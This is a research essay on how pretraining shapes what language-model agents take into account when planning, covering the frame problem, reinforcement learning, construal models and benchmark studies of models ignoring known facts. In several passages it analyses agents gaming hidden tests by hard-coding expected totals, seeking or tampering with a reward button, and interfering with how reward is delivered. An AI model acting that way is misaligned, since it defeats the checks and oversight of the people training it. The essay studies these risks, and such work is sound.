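# Pretrained world knowledge and what language-model agents take into account when they plan

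## What is a planner's scope, and where do language-model agents get the knowledge that fills it?

A planner is any system that chooses its actions by predicting their consequences. Its *scope* is the set of things, people and causal links that its plan takes into account or tries to affect. A chess program has a very small scope, which includes the pieces and the opponent's replies but not the opponent's nerves or the program's own power supply. A person who plays for money may well consider the opponent's nerves too. Scope matters for AI safety because an agent whose plans take into account the people who test and correct it is much harder to oversee than one whose plans cover only a chessboard. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are trained on a lot of text about people, companies and AI training before anyone trains them to act.

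A coding agent is a language model that can open files, edit them and run programs. If someone at a company asks it to fix a function that returns the wrong total for an invoice, the agent's plan may cover only the code. It may also cover the hidden tests, which the company runs on the finished patch and does not show to the agent, and the reviewer, an engineer with little time who will read the patch. It may even cover the company that trains the model and will adjust it according to how this attempt scores.

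All of these plans could end in the same two-line patch, so the patch alone does not reveal the scope. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1984), in *Cognitive Wheels*, an essay on planning in AI, suggested a way to tell: vary the facts and ask whether the behaviour would vary with them. Would he have made his midnight snack in the same way if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned? For the coding agent, one can announce that there are no hidden tests, or that nobody will review the patch, and compare the results. If the patch changes, the fact was in scope. (The check misses facts that the agent weighed and found to make no difference.)

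A plan can affect things outside the planner's scope. The patch might break another team's monthly report, and if the agent never considered that team, the damage is outside its scope. Scope also differs from the breadth of a goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses "broadly-scoped goals" for goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations. An agent that wants only a passing grade on this one bug has a narrow goal, but it may still plan around the reviewer because she could keep it from getting that grade.

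### The frame problem

No planner can consider everything, a problem AI researchers met early as the *frame problem*. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised it in 1969 as a difficulty in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, it should still be blue, but this doesn't follow from the rules, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The designer has to add a *frame axiom*, a statement that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and then another for nearly every pairing of an action with a property. A hundred actions and a thousand properties would require close to a hundred thousand frame axioms.

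The natural remedy is a default rule that a property persists unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because a new premise can never cancel an old conclusion, so researchers had to build logics in which it can. The technical form of the problem is now more or less solved.

Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for the harder problem of how a system with a vast number of beliefs finds the few that matter to what it is about to do. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, described it as the difficulty of explaining how non-magical systems stay sensitive to relevance when relevance depends on context.

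Dennett illustrates this with three robots, each destroyed by a bomb. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, so when R1 pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. R1 knows the bomb is on the wagon but fails to connect that fact with its plan. The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of whatever it intends to do. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The last robot, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it sits outside the door, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

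A fixed list of what is relevant is hard to write because relevance depends on the task. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that part of the shelf is now bare. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nothing can be ruled out before looking at the particular case, and he compared the robot's problem to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking.

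Better information would not have saved the robots. Dennett argues that even if R1D1 had perfect probabilities for every effect of every action, it would still have to pick out the one about the bomb. "A walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff", he wrote, unless its design lets it find the right bits of knowledge at the right times. He also noted that AI designers begin with a machine that has no information about the world, and that they might skip learning and install what an adult would know. They would then have to decide what information to put in and how to store it so that the agent can use it in time. Pretraining on text, described below, seems to put in an enormous amount of information, but it is less clear how well it stores that information for timely use. *ProRAC* (2025), a study of language models reasoning about actions, traced typical errors to the frame problem and two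 related problems, identifying an action's indirect effects and the conditions it needs in order to work. The models it tested, including DeepSeek-V3, are no longer the strongest, so the finding is only a reason to keep the question open.

### Learning from the environment alone

Much of the older writing about what an AI agent would come to plan around was based on an agent that learns everything by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning* (RL). The agent attempts a task, called an *episode*, and receives a *reward*, a number that records how well it did. Training then changes the agent's *policy* so that behaviour which earned reward becomes more likely. The policy is the rule that determines the agent's next action from what it has observed so far and any goal it has received. In a neural network, the parameters, often billions of numbers, determine the policy. A *checkpoint*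 is a saved copy of those parameters at one moment in training, which lets researchers compare the agent at different stages of training.

An agent trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so it acts randomly at first. It learns only from its environment. Such an agent can learn to dig for diamonds by playing the video game Minecraft, but it won't learn from playing that a company sells the game.

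There is a mathematical result on how much such an agent must learn. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent which reliably reaches a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a predictive model of its environment encoded in its policy. The proof offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. A competent agent goes for the likelier one, so its choice gives away which it treats as likelier, and enough of these choices pin down the probabilities. Let *P* be the true chance that an action leads from one state to another, and *P̂* the estimate one can extract from the policy. Let *n* be the longest chain of sub-goals the agent can handle, and *δ* its shortfall from the best possible success rate. Then

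$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Take chains of up to 51 sub-goals and a shortfall of at most 10%. For an event that happens half the time, the error is at most about 0.11. For an event that happens once in a hundred tries the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability of the event, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and remain within the bound. Richens and colleagues point this out themselves: agents that fall short of perfection need not learn rare transitions. They also show that nothing can be recovered from an agent that optimises only for the very next state. (The theorems assume a finite environment which the agent observes in full, and real offices are neither.)

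So to become competent, an agent has to learn about its environment, mostly the parts it encounters often. Suppose a developer trained a coding agent from scratch in a sandbox where it submits files and receives a number. It would have to learn how edits change a program's behaviour and which edits tend to raise the number. Its only evidence of the reviewer and the company would be regularities in that number. It might eventually learn to exploit those regularities, and there is an argument that an agent's scope widens whenever a wider scope improves its results, but it would have to find each step by experiment.

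### Reading first, acting later

Developers of language models, by contrast, *pretrain* a model before they apply RL. They train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and this produces a *base model*. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented the whole training process for one family of models in *Olmo 3* and released the data and intermediate checkpoints. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on another 100 billion chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering, and then on long documents.

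The team turned the base model into an assistant only after this. It trained the model on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with RL on tasks such as mathematics and coding problems. For the larger model, the base stages took about 47 days and the later stages about nine. The first two of these later steps are optional, since Ettinger and colleagues also ran RL directly on a base model. Base training also overlaps somewhat with the later stages, because the team deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the 100 billion tokens used in the middle of base training.

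The RL stage is a loop in which a generator produces attempts and a trainer updates the policy on them, as described in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an account of the energy that went into the same models. The developers discarded tasks that the model already passed too often, because those carried too little signal. In RL, the model learns from the difference between attempts that score well and attempts that score badly. If the better attempts at the invoice bug are the ones in which the agent thought about hidden tests, training can reinforce that thinking, whether or not anyone intended it.

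This stage has grown quickly. In a review of 2025 excerpted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RL on automatically checkable rewards the year's new major stage of training. According to the RLHF Book's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, one reason this didn't happen sooner is that base models first had to become good enough. Agents can also get a head start from sources other than text. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), the agent Dreamer 4 gets general knowledge from videos and then practises inside its own learned simulation of Minecraft.

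*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that learning to predict text teaches a model to infer, partially and with errors, what the writer believes, wants and intends, because those things help predict the next word. Andreas illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia in which some writers believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 short articles without telling it who wrote each one. A simple classifier could then identify the type of writer with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. Andreas also notes that this training doesn't require the model to act or to achieve anything beyond prediction, so the base model has knowledge it could use in a plan that includes the reviewer, but no task that calls for such a plan.

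The text also covers AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist to find discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, and it flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data. Blocklists are imprecise, so that figure doesn't measure how much text explains AI training. But the discussion of AI that models read ranges from science fiction to technical papers on systems that game their rewards or scheme against their developers. It also affects how models behave. On questions that offered an AI assistant a well-behaved and a misbehaving option, models trained on the full data picked the misbehaving one 45% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained on the filtered data. The gap shrank but did not close after further training on example answers and preference pairs, without RL.

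### Absent, available, attended

A fact can relate to an agent's plan in three ways. It can be *absent* from the model, like the fact that the reviewer of the invoice patch leaves at four, which was not on any web page. The agent may still learn this during the episode, from a calendar file. A fact can be *available*, meaning that the model can state or apply it when asked. For example, a current model will explain, if asked, that companies check coding agents with tests the agents cannot see. Or a fact can be part of the *attended scope*, the available knowledge that the model uses unprompted when it plans. An agent attends to hidden tests when it handles empty invoices because an unseen test would probably try one. It also attends to them when it guesses the test inputs and hard-codes the expected totals, so a wide scope can support both good and bad work.

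Knowledge can be available to a model to different degrees, depending on how one asks and how much the model may reason first. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the source text up to the point where the fact appears, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. *Inside-Out* (2025), which examined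 models' internals, also found strong signs that models hold factual knowledge their outputs do not express.

All of these tests prompt the model for the knowledge, though. A coding agent given only a bug report has to recall what it knows about hidden tests without being prompted. Ngo and colleagues observed in 2022 that language models knew a great deal about the world but did not reliably apply it. They expected training to change this, since using such knowledge would earn more reward on many tasks. Experiments on knowledge that models have but don't use are relevant to the observation. The expectation is a prediction about RL, and for language-model agents it changes the question from what an agent could find out to which of the facts already available to it, about people and AI, RL teaches it to use.

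## Which steps of the argument for widening scope does pretraining change?

An agent that learns only from its environment can still end up planning around tests, reviewers and developers, if doing so earns it more reward. For an agent trained from scratch, the argument runs as follows:

1. A plan that takes more facts into account sometimes earns more reward than a plan that takes fewer into account.
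2. Training makes behaviour that earns more reward more likely.
3. An agent cannot plan around a fact it has not learned. An agent trained from scratch has to learn such facts from its environment, which costs it time and reward.
4. So the agent's scope widens only where the extra reward repays the cost of learning.

Pretraining mainly makes learning easier. A model that has read thousands of discussions of software testing doesn't have to work out from a low score that there might be a test it cannot see. Less obviously, pretraining also changes what the agent tries at the start of RL, which matters for the premise about training. It doesn't change whether wider plans earn more. The coding agent gains by considering hidden tests only if the company has some and they check things the visible tests miss, regardless of what the model has read.

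In the older argument, an agent could arrive at a very wide scope without reading any text. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that receives a large reward when something about the world satisfies the people in charge, and must work out what that something is. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because the reward also arrived every time the agent did well. An agent that believes this has an incentive to interfere with how its reward is provided. But to reach this conclusion from its own data, the agent must be good enough at inference to model how the reward gets to it, which is why the argument concerns advanced agents. A pretrained model can read about how rewards are delivered long before it is good at working out the causes of its own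 observations.

### What a fact is worth to a plan

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, the cognitive scientists Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) formally modeled a closely related trade-off. They asked which details of a task a planner with limited attention should keep in mind. They call the planner's simplified picture of the task a *construal*, which is a subset of the task's cause-and-effect relationships.

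In their example, a person is moving around a living room, where pulling on the coffee table moves it and walking into the couch stops the person. If the person considers the table but not the couch, they may plan to pull the table backwards across the room, and then stumble over the couch when they try it.

In the mathematics, each relationship *φ* gives a probability for what happens next (*s′*), given the current state (*s*) and the action (*a*). To get its simplified predictions, the planner multiplies together the relationships in its construal *c*, and then divides by a number *Z* that makes the probabilities add up to one:

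$$P_c(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{\phi \in c} \phi(s' \mid s,a)$$

For the coding agent, one relationship might be that changing a line of code changes the invoice total. Another might be that the patch fails if a hidden test uses an invoice with no items. An agent that leaves out the second relationship plans as if no such test existed.

The value of a construal, which Ho and colleagues call its value of representation, is then

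$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

Here *π_c* is the best plan the agent can find using the construal, *U(π_c)* is how well that plan does in the real task, and *C(c)* is the cost of holding the construal in mind, defined as the number of relationships in it. The agent plans in the simplified world but gets its results in the real one, so a construal can leave out a great deal and still be excellent if the plan works. Ignoring something lowers *U(π_c)* only if it leads to a worse plan. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives the example of a driver overtaking another car. If she considers only that car, she might crash into another one in the passing lane, so the other cars are worth her attention.

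Ho and colleagues tested the model on people solving mazes. In the first experiment, 161 participants steered a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model subtracted one point for every step and one for every obstacle in the construal, so an obstacle was worth considering, roughly, if overlooking it would waste more than one step. The researchers calculated the value of every subset of the obstacles, 128 per maze, and used these values to predict which obstacles people would notice. The ratings generally followed the predictions.

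People might just remember whatever they passed, so a later experiment included obstacles that were far from the best route but mattered for choosing it. The model again predicted what participants remembered. It still helped to explain their memory after the researchers accounted for the answers of two other groups, one that had looked at the same patterns without planning and one that had followed a marked trail along someone else's route. In another version, participants had to uncover obstacles with the mouse before moving, and the model predicted which ones they uncovered and how long they looked at them. The researchers also compared the model with ten alternative explanations, such as distance from the route and ordinary search through possible moves. Removing the model from the combined analysis always worsened the fit the most or second most.

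This is good evidence that human attention in small mazes roughly follows the formula. It isn't evidence about language models, and it doesn't explain how anyone finds the right construal. Ho and colleagues leave that question open and warn against treating their calculation as a description of how people think. Seven obstacles give 128 subsets to check, but fifty facts about a company would give more than a quadrillion. A planner that checked them all would, like Dennett's last robot, still be deliberating when it needed to act.

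The participants also had nothing to learn about the obstacles, which were either already on the screen or revealed by one mouse movement. They only had to choose which ones to use. A pretrained model is in a somewhat similar position with hidden tests, but an agent trained from scratch would have to learn about them.

### Adding the cost of learning

To compare the two agents, the formula needs a term for learning. The term below is not part of Ho and colleagues' model, nor a published result. It is an extension for the purposes of this comparison:

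$$V(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c) - \frac{L(c)}{N}$$

*L(c)* is the total reward the agent gives up to learn the parts of the construal it doesn't already know, and *N* is the number of episodes over which it spreads that loss.

Suppose that the coding agent fixes a bug successfully 60% of the time if it ignores hidden tests and 66% of the time if it considers them. Considering them takes extra computation, which costs the equivalent of 0.02 in success rate, perhaps because the agent sometimes runs out of time. An agent trained from scratch also loses 100 successes' worth of reward while finding out about the tests. Over 1,000 episodes, this comes to 0.10 per episode. The pretrained agent pays nothing for this. (All these numbers are invented.)

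| Agent and situation | Gain in success rate | Computation | Learning, per episode | Net value of considering the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Pretrained | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Pretrained, but the tests make no difference | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |

Considering the tests improves the pretrained agent's performance but worsens that of the agent trained from scratch, even though both have the same task, tests and reward. An argument about scope based only on the task and the reward will therefore be wrong about one of them.

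In the last row of the table, the agent knows about hidden tests but has no use for the knowledge, for instance because the hidden tests only repeat the visible ones. Considering them then wastes a little computation, so knowledge alone doesn't widen scope, at least in an agent that does what is best for it. But if developers don't penalize a real agent for extra thinking, it may be under almost no pressure to stop considering tests that make no difference.

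The gain in the formula is also easy to overestimate, because it should be measured against the best *narrower* plan, which can be very good. A coding agent that habitually tries every function on an empty input may already succeed 66% of the time without considering what the company does with the patch. Considering the hidden tests would then require more planning without improving the result. I think this is the weakest point in the premise that wider plans sometimes earn more. The premise is true, but a simple habit can often provide most of the benefit of understanding why the habit works. Understanding helps more when the tests change so often that no fixed set of habits covers them.

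On the other hand, weighing facts one at a time can make widening look less worthwhile than it is. Ho and colleagues' model assigns value to the whole construal, and facts that are useless separately can be useful together. Knowing that hidden tests exist may not help an agent unless it also knows what test writers like to try, such as empty invoices and negative amounts. An agent trained from scratch would gain nothing from learning either fact alone, so its reward wouldn't guide it towards learning both. A pretrained model may well have learned both from the same textbook. If many facts about people and institutions are useful only in combination, pretraining saves the agent more work than the example suggests.

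### How much does the cost of learning matter?

RL theorists usually evaluate learning by *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. Some also ask how much information the agent has to acquire. *Deciding What to Learn* (2021) starts from the observation that anything an agent might try to learn requires an amount of information about its environment that can be quantified, so some things are easier to learn than others. An agent might do better to aim for a decent policy that it can learn quickly than for the best possible policy, which might take far more information.

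*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) applies the same idea to the agent's model of its environment. A limited agent may be unable to learn a model good enough for perfect planning, so it has to accept some loss and use a simpler one. The paper's algorithm looks for a compressed model that the agent can feasibly learn. One can set the largest acceptable loss and find the simplest model that stays within it, or set a limit on the agent's capacity and find the best model that fits.

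In this theory, learning means reducing uncertainty, so the agent has nothing to learn about a fact it is already certain of. This is why the table contains zeros, but they are an idealisation. The pretrained agent knows that companies often use hidden tests, but not whether this company does or what its tests check, and it may wrongly assume that there are some. It still has to learn these details from its environment, although it has a much better idea of what to look for.

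The agent has to learn only once, so the deduction for learning is spread over all its training episodes. In the example, the deduction is 0.10 per episode over 1,000 episodes but only 0.01 over 10,000, and considering the tests is then worth +0.03 to the agent trained from scratch. The value is negative for this agent and positive for the pretrained one only if training lasts fewer than 2,500 episodes. So under the older argument, an agent trained from scratch may also widen its scope, given enough training on tasks where a wider plan is worth more.

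For facts like the existence of hidden tests, pretraining mostly makes scope widen sooner, perhaps in the first episode. A developer who expected it to widen slowly would then have less time to notice than they had counted on. Pretraining may make a larger difference for other facts. The habits of a particular kind of reviewer, or the existence of the company that trains the model, might affect the score so little that no realistic amount of RL would reveal them. A pretrained model can still know these things, because it learned them by predicting text and not through their effect on its reward.

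An agent trained from scratch mostly learns about things because they affect what it observes and how it scores, so by the time it knows about the reviewer, it has probably already found some use for the knowledge. A pretrained model acquires this knowledge whether or not it is useful for the task, and may never use it. This may be a bigger change than the learning that pretraining makes unnecessary.

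### Training doesn't do the sum

RL reinforces what worked in the attempts the agent made, without calculating the value of a construal. Attempts the agent never made have no effect on training.

A video game might have a glitch that awards a million points for pressing exactly the right 300 keys in a row. Exploiting it would be by far the best policy, but an agent trained from scratch would almost certainly never find it, so training would have nothing to reinforce. An agent may also settle into a strategy that works fairly well, which makes it even less likely to stumble on a better one. So training favours higher-reward behaviour only among the things an agent actually tries.

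Likewise, considering the hidden tests may be worth +0.04 to the pretrained agent, but RL can't reinforce this if the agent never considers them in any attempt. How often a model has to try something before RL reinforces it is a separate question. An agent might also keep a habit worth −0.02, because such a small difference is hard to detect among noisy scores.

Here pretraining makes a second difference, which the learning term doesn't capture. An agent with random parameters begins by submitting gibberish, without taking a reviewer into account. A pretrained model's first attempts resemble things people have written, and programmers often write about tests and reviewers, so the model may take them into account in some of its attempts from the start. If those attempts score better, training can make attempts like them more common without the agent ever having to discover that reviewers exist.

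So pretraining changes the premise about learning by making facts easier to learn, and it also changes what later training can select from. The second effect is probably more important for predicting what an RL run will do. Even if a model needs no further training to learn a fact and would get more reward by using it, the fact may never enter a plan because it never comes up in the model's reasoning.

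### Does knowing about a reward button make an agent press it?

People discussed this question on an AI alignment forum, starting from an imagined agent that has some pretraining and then learns by RL. A person watches the agent through a webcam and presses a button whenever its activities make her smile, and each press reinforces whatever the agent has just been doing. The question is what such an agent would end up caring about.

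One participant argued that a pretrained model can predict without exploration that pressing the button gets more reward than doing what the humans want. Even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would give this answer if prompted. The agent only needs to explore enough to act on an analogy between its own situation and the text it was trained on about RL and AI disasters, and to receive reward for doing so.

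The reply was that this is a fact in the agent's world model, not a motive in its policy, just as people can know that their brains have a reward centre and learn by something like RL without caring primarily about reward.

This prompted a story about how the fact might become a motive:

- The agent looks at its surroundings and its past actions, and guesses that this is the "make humans smile" task that it has read about.
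- It does what a language model does and continues the text in a likely way. In this case, the likely continuation is an action aimed at the reward button.
- The action succeeds, so training reinforces it, and the agent becomes one that presses the button.

The story persuaded at least one participant to more strongly favour training only a model's written reasoning, not the outcomes that reasoning produces.

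I think the story partly answers the reply. It shows that the agent can start without wanting reward, as long as it has some tendency to act like the AI systems it has read about, which training can then reinforce. The experiment by Tice and colleagues gives some support for such a tendency, since models that had read more about AI chose the misbehaving option more often. But choosing an answer to a question about a hypothetical assistant is very different from pressing a button. The story also requires that the agent be able to press the button and that pressing it be a likely continuation. Between pretraining and RL, developers usually train a model on examples of a helpful assistant, and after this the most likely continuation may be to carry on with the task.

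The reply is right that knowledge doesn't supply a motive, but its comparison with people is less convincing. People come to value food and friends many years before anyone tells them about reward centres, whereas a language model has read about reward before RL begins. (Whether this order makes a model more likely to deceive its trainers is a separate dispute.) One earlier argument was that RL wouldn't produce reward-seekers because an agent early in training doesn't know what reward is, and so has no thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. That argument fails for a pretrained model, but its failure shows only that such thoughts could occur and earn reward.

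A post on a related proposal, *Reward button alignment*, separates knowledge from motive more clearly. It concerns a hypothetical future AI that learns in the way the brain does. Its designers would first let it acquire a good understanding of the world, for example from videos, and only then let it see someone pressing a reward button. Since a press reliably comes just before the reward, the AI would come to find the press itself motivating. The understanding comes first in this proposal, but the motive still takes experience. (Its proposer describes it as a terrible plan, and uses it to argue about what would go wrong.)

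The discussion under *Reward button alignment* illustrates what knowledge does contribute. If dogs understood English, you could tell a dog that it would get a treat for walking on its hind legs, and it would try. Since dogs don't, trainers have to reward one small step after another until the dog gets there. In terms of the formula, language removes most of the learning cost, but telling the dog would work only because it already likes treats.

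It isn't obvious that an agent trained with a reward button would end up wanting the button pressed. One commenter pointed out that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or to find a better one, and that an AI might also come to want something other than the press. The reply was that an AI that keeps learning would find every substitute disappointing and soon work out that only the real button brings reward. This wouldn't apply to a language model that developers deploy without further updates, because nothing would then correct a mistaken generalisation.

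### Knowing, wanting and taking into account

Much of this exchange is about what an agent wants, but an agent can take something into account without wanting it. The same discussion quotes an argument about an AI that people have rewarded for putting trash in a trash can. The AI might fully understand that a button causes its training updates. According to the argument, it would leave the button alone, because pressing it could make the AI care about the button, and then it would put away less trash.

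If this is right, the AI has no desire for reward, but the button is still within its scope, because it has considered how the button would affect its own future behaviour and changed its plan as a result. The AI may therefore still be planning around its own training, which wouldn't much reassure someone worried about scope. It would be reassuring if the AI knew about the button and never thought of it while deciding what to do with the trash, but neither side of the exchange gives much reason to expect this.

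The agent still needs a motive, because a fact is worth considering only if it bears on something the agent is trying to do. But an ordinary motive is enough. The coding agent can consider hidden tests without wanting reward for its own sake. It may want only to produce a patch that works, and thinking about unseen tests helps it anticipate how the patch could fail. Pretraining also bears on Cohen and colleagues' puzzle, because a pretrained agent can know from its reading that the people in charge meant to reward a clean room and not the sending of the reward. But this is only a fact in its world model, and whether the agent acts on it depends on what training has reinforced.

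One proposal in the discussion is to keep the reward out of sight. The AI sends an email, its developers pause it, read the email and decide on a score, and then deliver the reward as they restart it. The AI never sees a button or a disapproving face, so it has nothing to associate with the reward except sending a good email. For an agent that has to learn from what it observes, this should make the people behind the score very hard to discover. The protection is weaker for an agent that has read about how developers score AI systems, because it can suspect that someone is reading its email without ever having seen them do it. Hiding the button doesn't remove this background knowledge, so the protection depends on whether the agent thinks of it when writing the email.

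## Can a model know something relevant and still leave it out of its plans?

Language models often fail to use facts that they can state when asked. They can also write down the right fact and then act against it, or be distracted from it by an irrelevant detail. An agent that has read about graders may therefore still plan as if it had no grader, at least for now.

### When someone asks what is relevant

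Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, turned the frame problem into a prompt and gave it to 12 models, one of them in two versions, without any worked examples. The model plays a guide in a city where ten things are going on, including train delays, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, and mimosa blooming in a park. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to decide which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, then suggest a route. It also has to revise the route because construction has closed the path near the café and the visitor now wants to take a train to a museum afterwards.

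Oka had GPT-4o score each answer out of 60, with ten points each for selecting relevant information, keeping track of the current situation, logical consistency, adaptability, route quality and clarity. Over five attempts, OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. None of the small open models averaged above 28. Oka concluded that some of the closed models were beginning to be really able to answer the problem.

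This evidence is weak because it comes from a single scenario, and the only rater was one of the models being tested. The rater gave 28 points to the small model Phi-3 and 19 to a compressed version of it, although Oka describes their answers as superficially identical in content. Even with better scoring, the prompt would test only available knowledge, because it lists ten facts and asks which of them matter, while Dennett's robots had no such list. A model could do well on this test and still send a visitor past the collapsing building when asked only for directions.

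### When nobody asks

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive there to wash my car? All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking. Counting right answers to similar questions is not enough to study this failure, because a model might answer "drive" only because it always prefers driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore used Dennett's test for scope, changing one fact and checking whether the answer changed with it. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card instead should walk.

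They wrote 100 pairs of scenarios, usually differing by a word or two. In one version of each pair an unstated requirement applies, and in the other it doesn't. Let $p_A$ be how often a model picks the action that respects the requirement when it applies, and $p_R$ how often it picks the same action when the requirement is absent. Their measure, *selectivity*, is

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always drives gets every car-wash question right, but its selectivity is zero. These are the results for four of the ten models:

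| | Respects the requirement when it applies | Acts on it when it is absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

(The human figures are a little flattering, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios.)

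All ten models assumed a nonexistent requirement more often than they missed a real one. The requirements they missed were mostly that something be physically present, as a car must be at a car wash. The models chose correctly 73% of the time when this was the requirement, compared with 92–100% for other types. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on their car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

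Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking to driving as the distance *d* grew from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For a trip to a coffee shop, the preference for walking should fade with distance. For a car wash, there should be no such preference at any distance. But the two curves had much the same shape:

$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

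Here *s* is the log-odds of walking over driving, and *δ* is a roughly constant shift towards driving. Six of the seven models recommended walking for short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving at every distance, but it only slightly preferred walking even for coffee ten metres away.

So the need for the car affected these models' answers, but too weakly to determine them. Attended scope seems to come in degrees. Similarly, a coding agent might be slightly more careful because of hidden tests and still submit a patch that fails them.

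Leaving out a relevant fact matters more when the fact concerns safety. SAGE-Eval, a test described in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), draws on 104 safety facts and checks whether models raise them unprompted. In one example, a parent asks for a snack recipe for a 20-month-old that uses whole cherry tomatoes, which are a choking hazard. A companion set of harmless questions helps identify models that have only learned to refuse.

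### When the answer is already on the page

A model can also work out the right action and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this *knowing-doing gap* with a game in which an agent has 50 chances to press one of several buttons. Each button pays a random amount around its own average, so the agent has to choose between the best button so far and others that might pay more. A standard rule, the upper confidence bound (UCB), in its usual form gives each button *i* the score

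$$\bar{r}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

and presses the button with the highest one. Here *r̄ᵢ* is the button's average payout so far, *nᵢ* is how often the agent has pressed it, *t* is the total number of presses and *c* is a constant. The second term is a bonus for buttons the agent has hardly tried, and an untried button always comes first.

The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from 2024, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction). The model had no trouble recalling the answer, since it had written it just above its choice. A coding agent could similarly note that the hidden tests probably include an empty invoice, then submit a patch that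 handles only the visible ones.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that miss a problem from models that notice it and carry on. Its 1,145 tasks are all impossible as described, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and include numbers that could prompt a model to calculate an answer anyway. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of tasks. The researchers kept tasks that had made a strong model fail, so this figure doesn't show how well models do in everyday use.

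Claude Opus 4.7 missed the problem in 31.1% of tasks and GLM-5.1 in 28.6%, so they were about equally good at noticing it. But GLM-5.1 noticed the problem and went along with the request anyway in 44.0% of tasks, compared with 13.5% for Claude. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after noticing the problem, but their calculation excludes answers that noticed it and cleanly refused. Including those answers lowers the rate to about 62%.

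Wu and colleagues also retested four models on cases where the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway. When the researchers pointed out the problem, or asked about the underlying fact on its own, over 90% of the answers were correct. They conclude that the framing of the task suppresses knowledge the models have. But these models had already mentioned the problem the first time, so it isn't surprising that they knew about it. Cases where a model missed the problem altogether would be more informative, but the researchers didn't retest those.

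### Facts that get in the way

Wu and colleagues' models avoided the trap less often when a task contained more irrelevant numbers. But irrelevant detail doesn't always distract models. When Li and colleagues added a clause about the colour of a couch's cover, the models' answers hardly changed. A number may distract more because it gives the model something to calculate.

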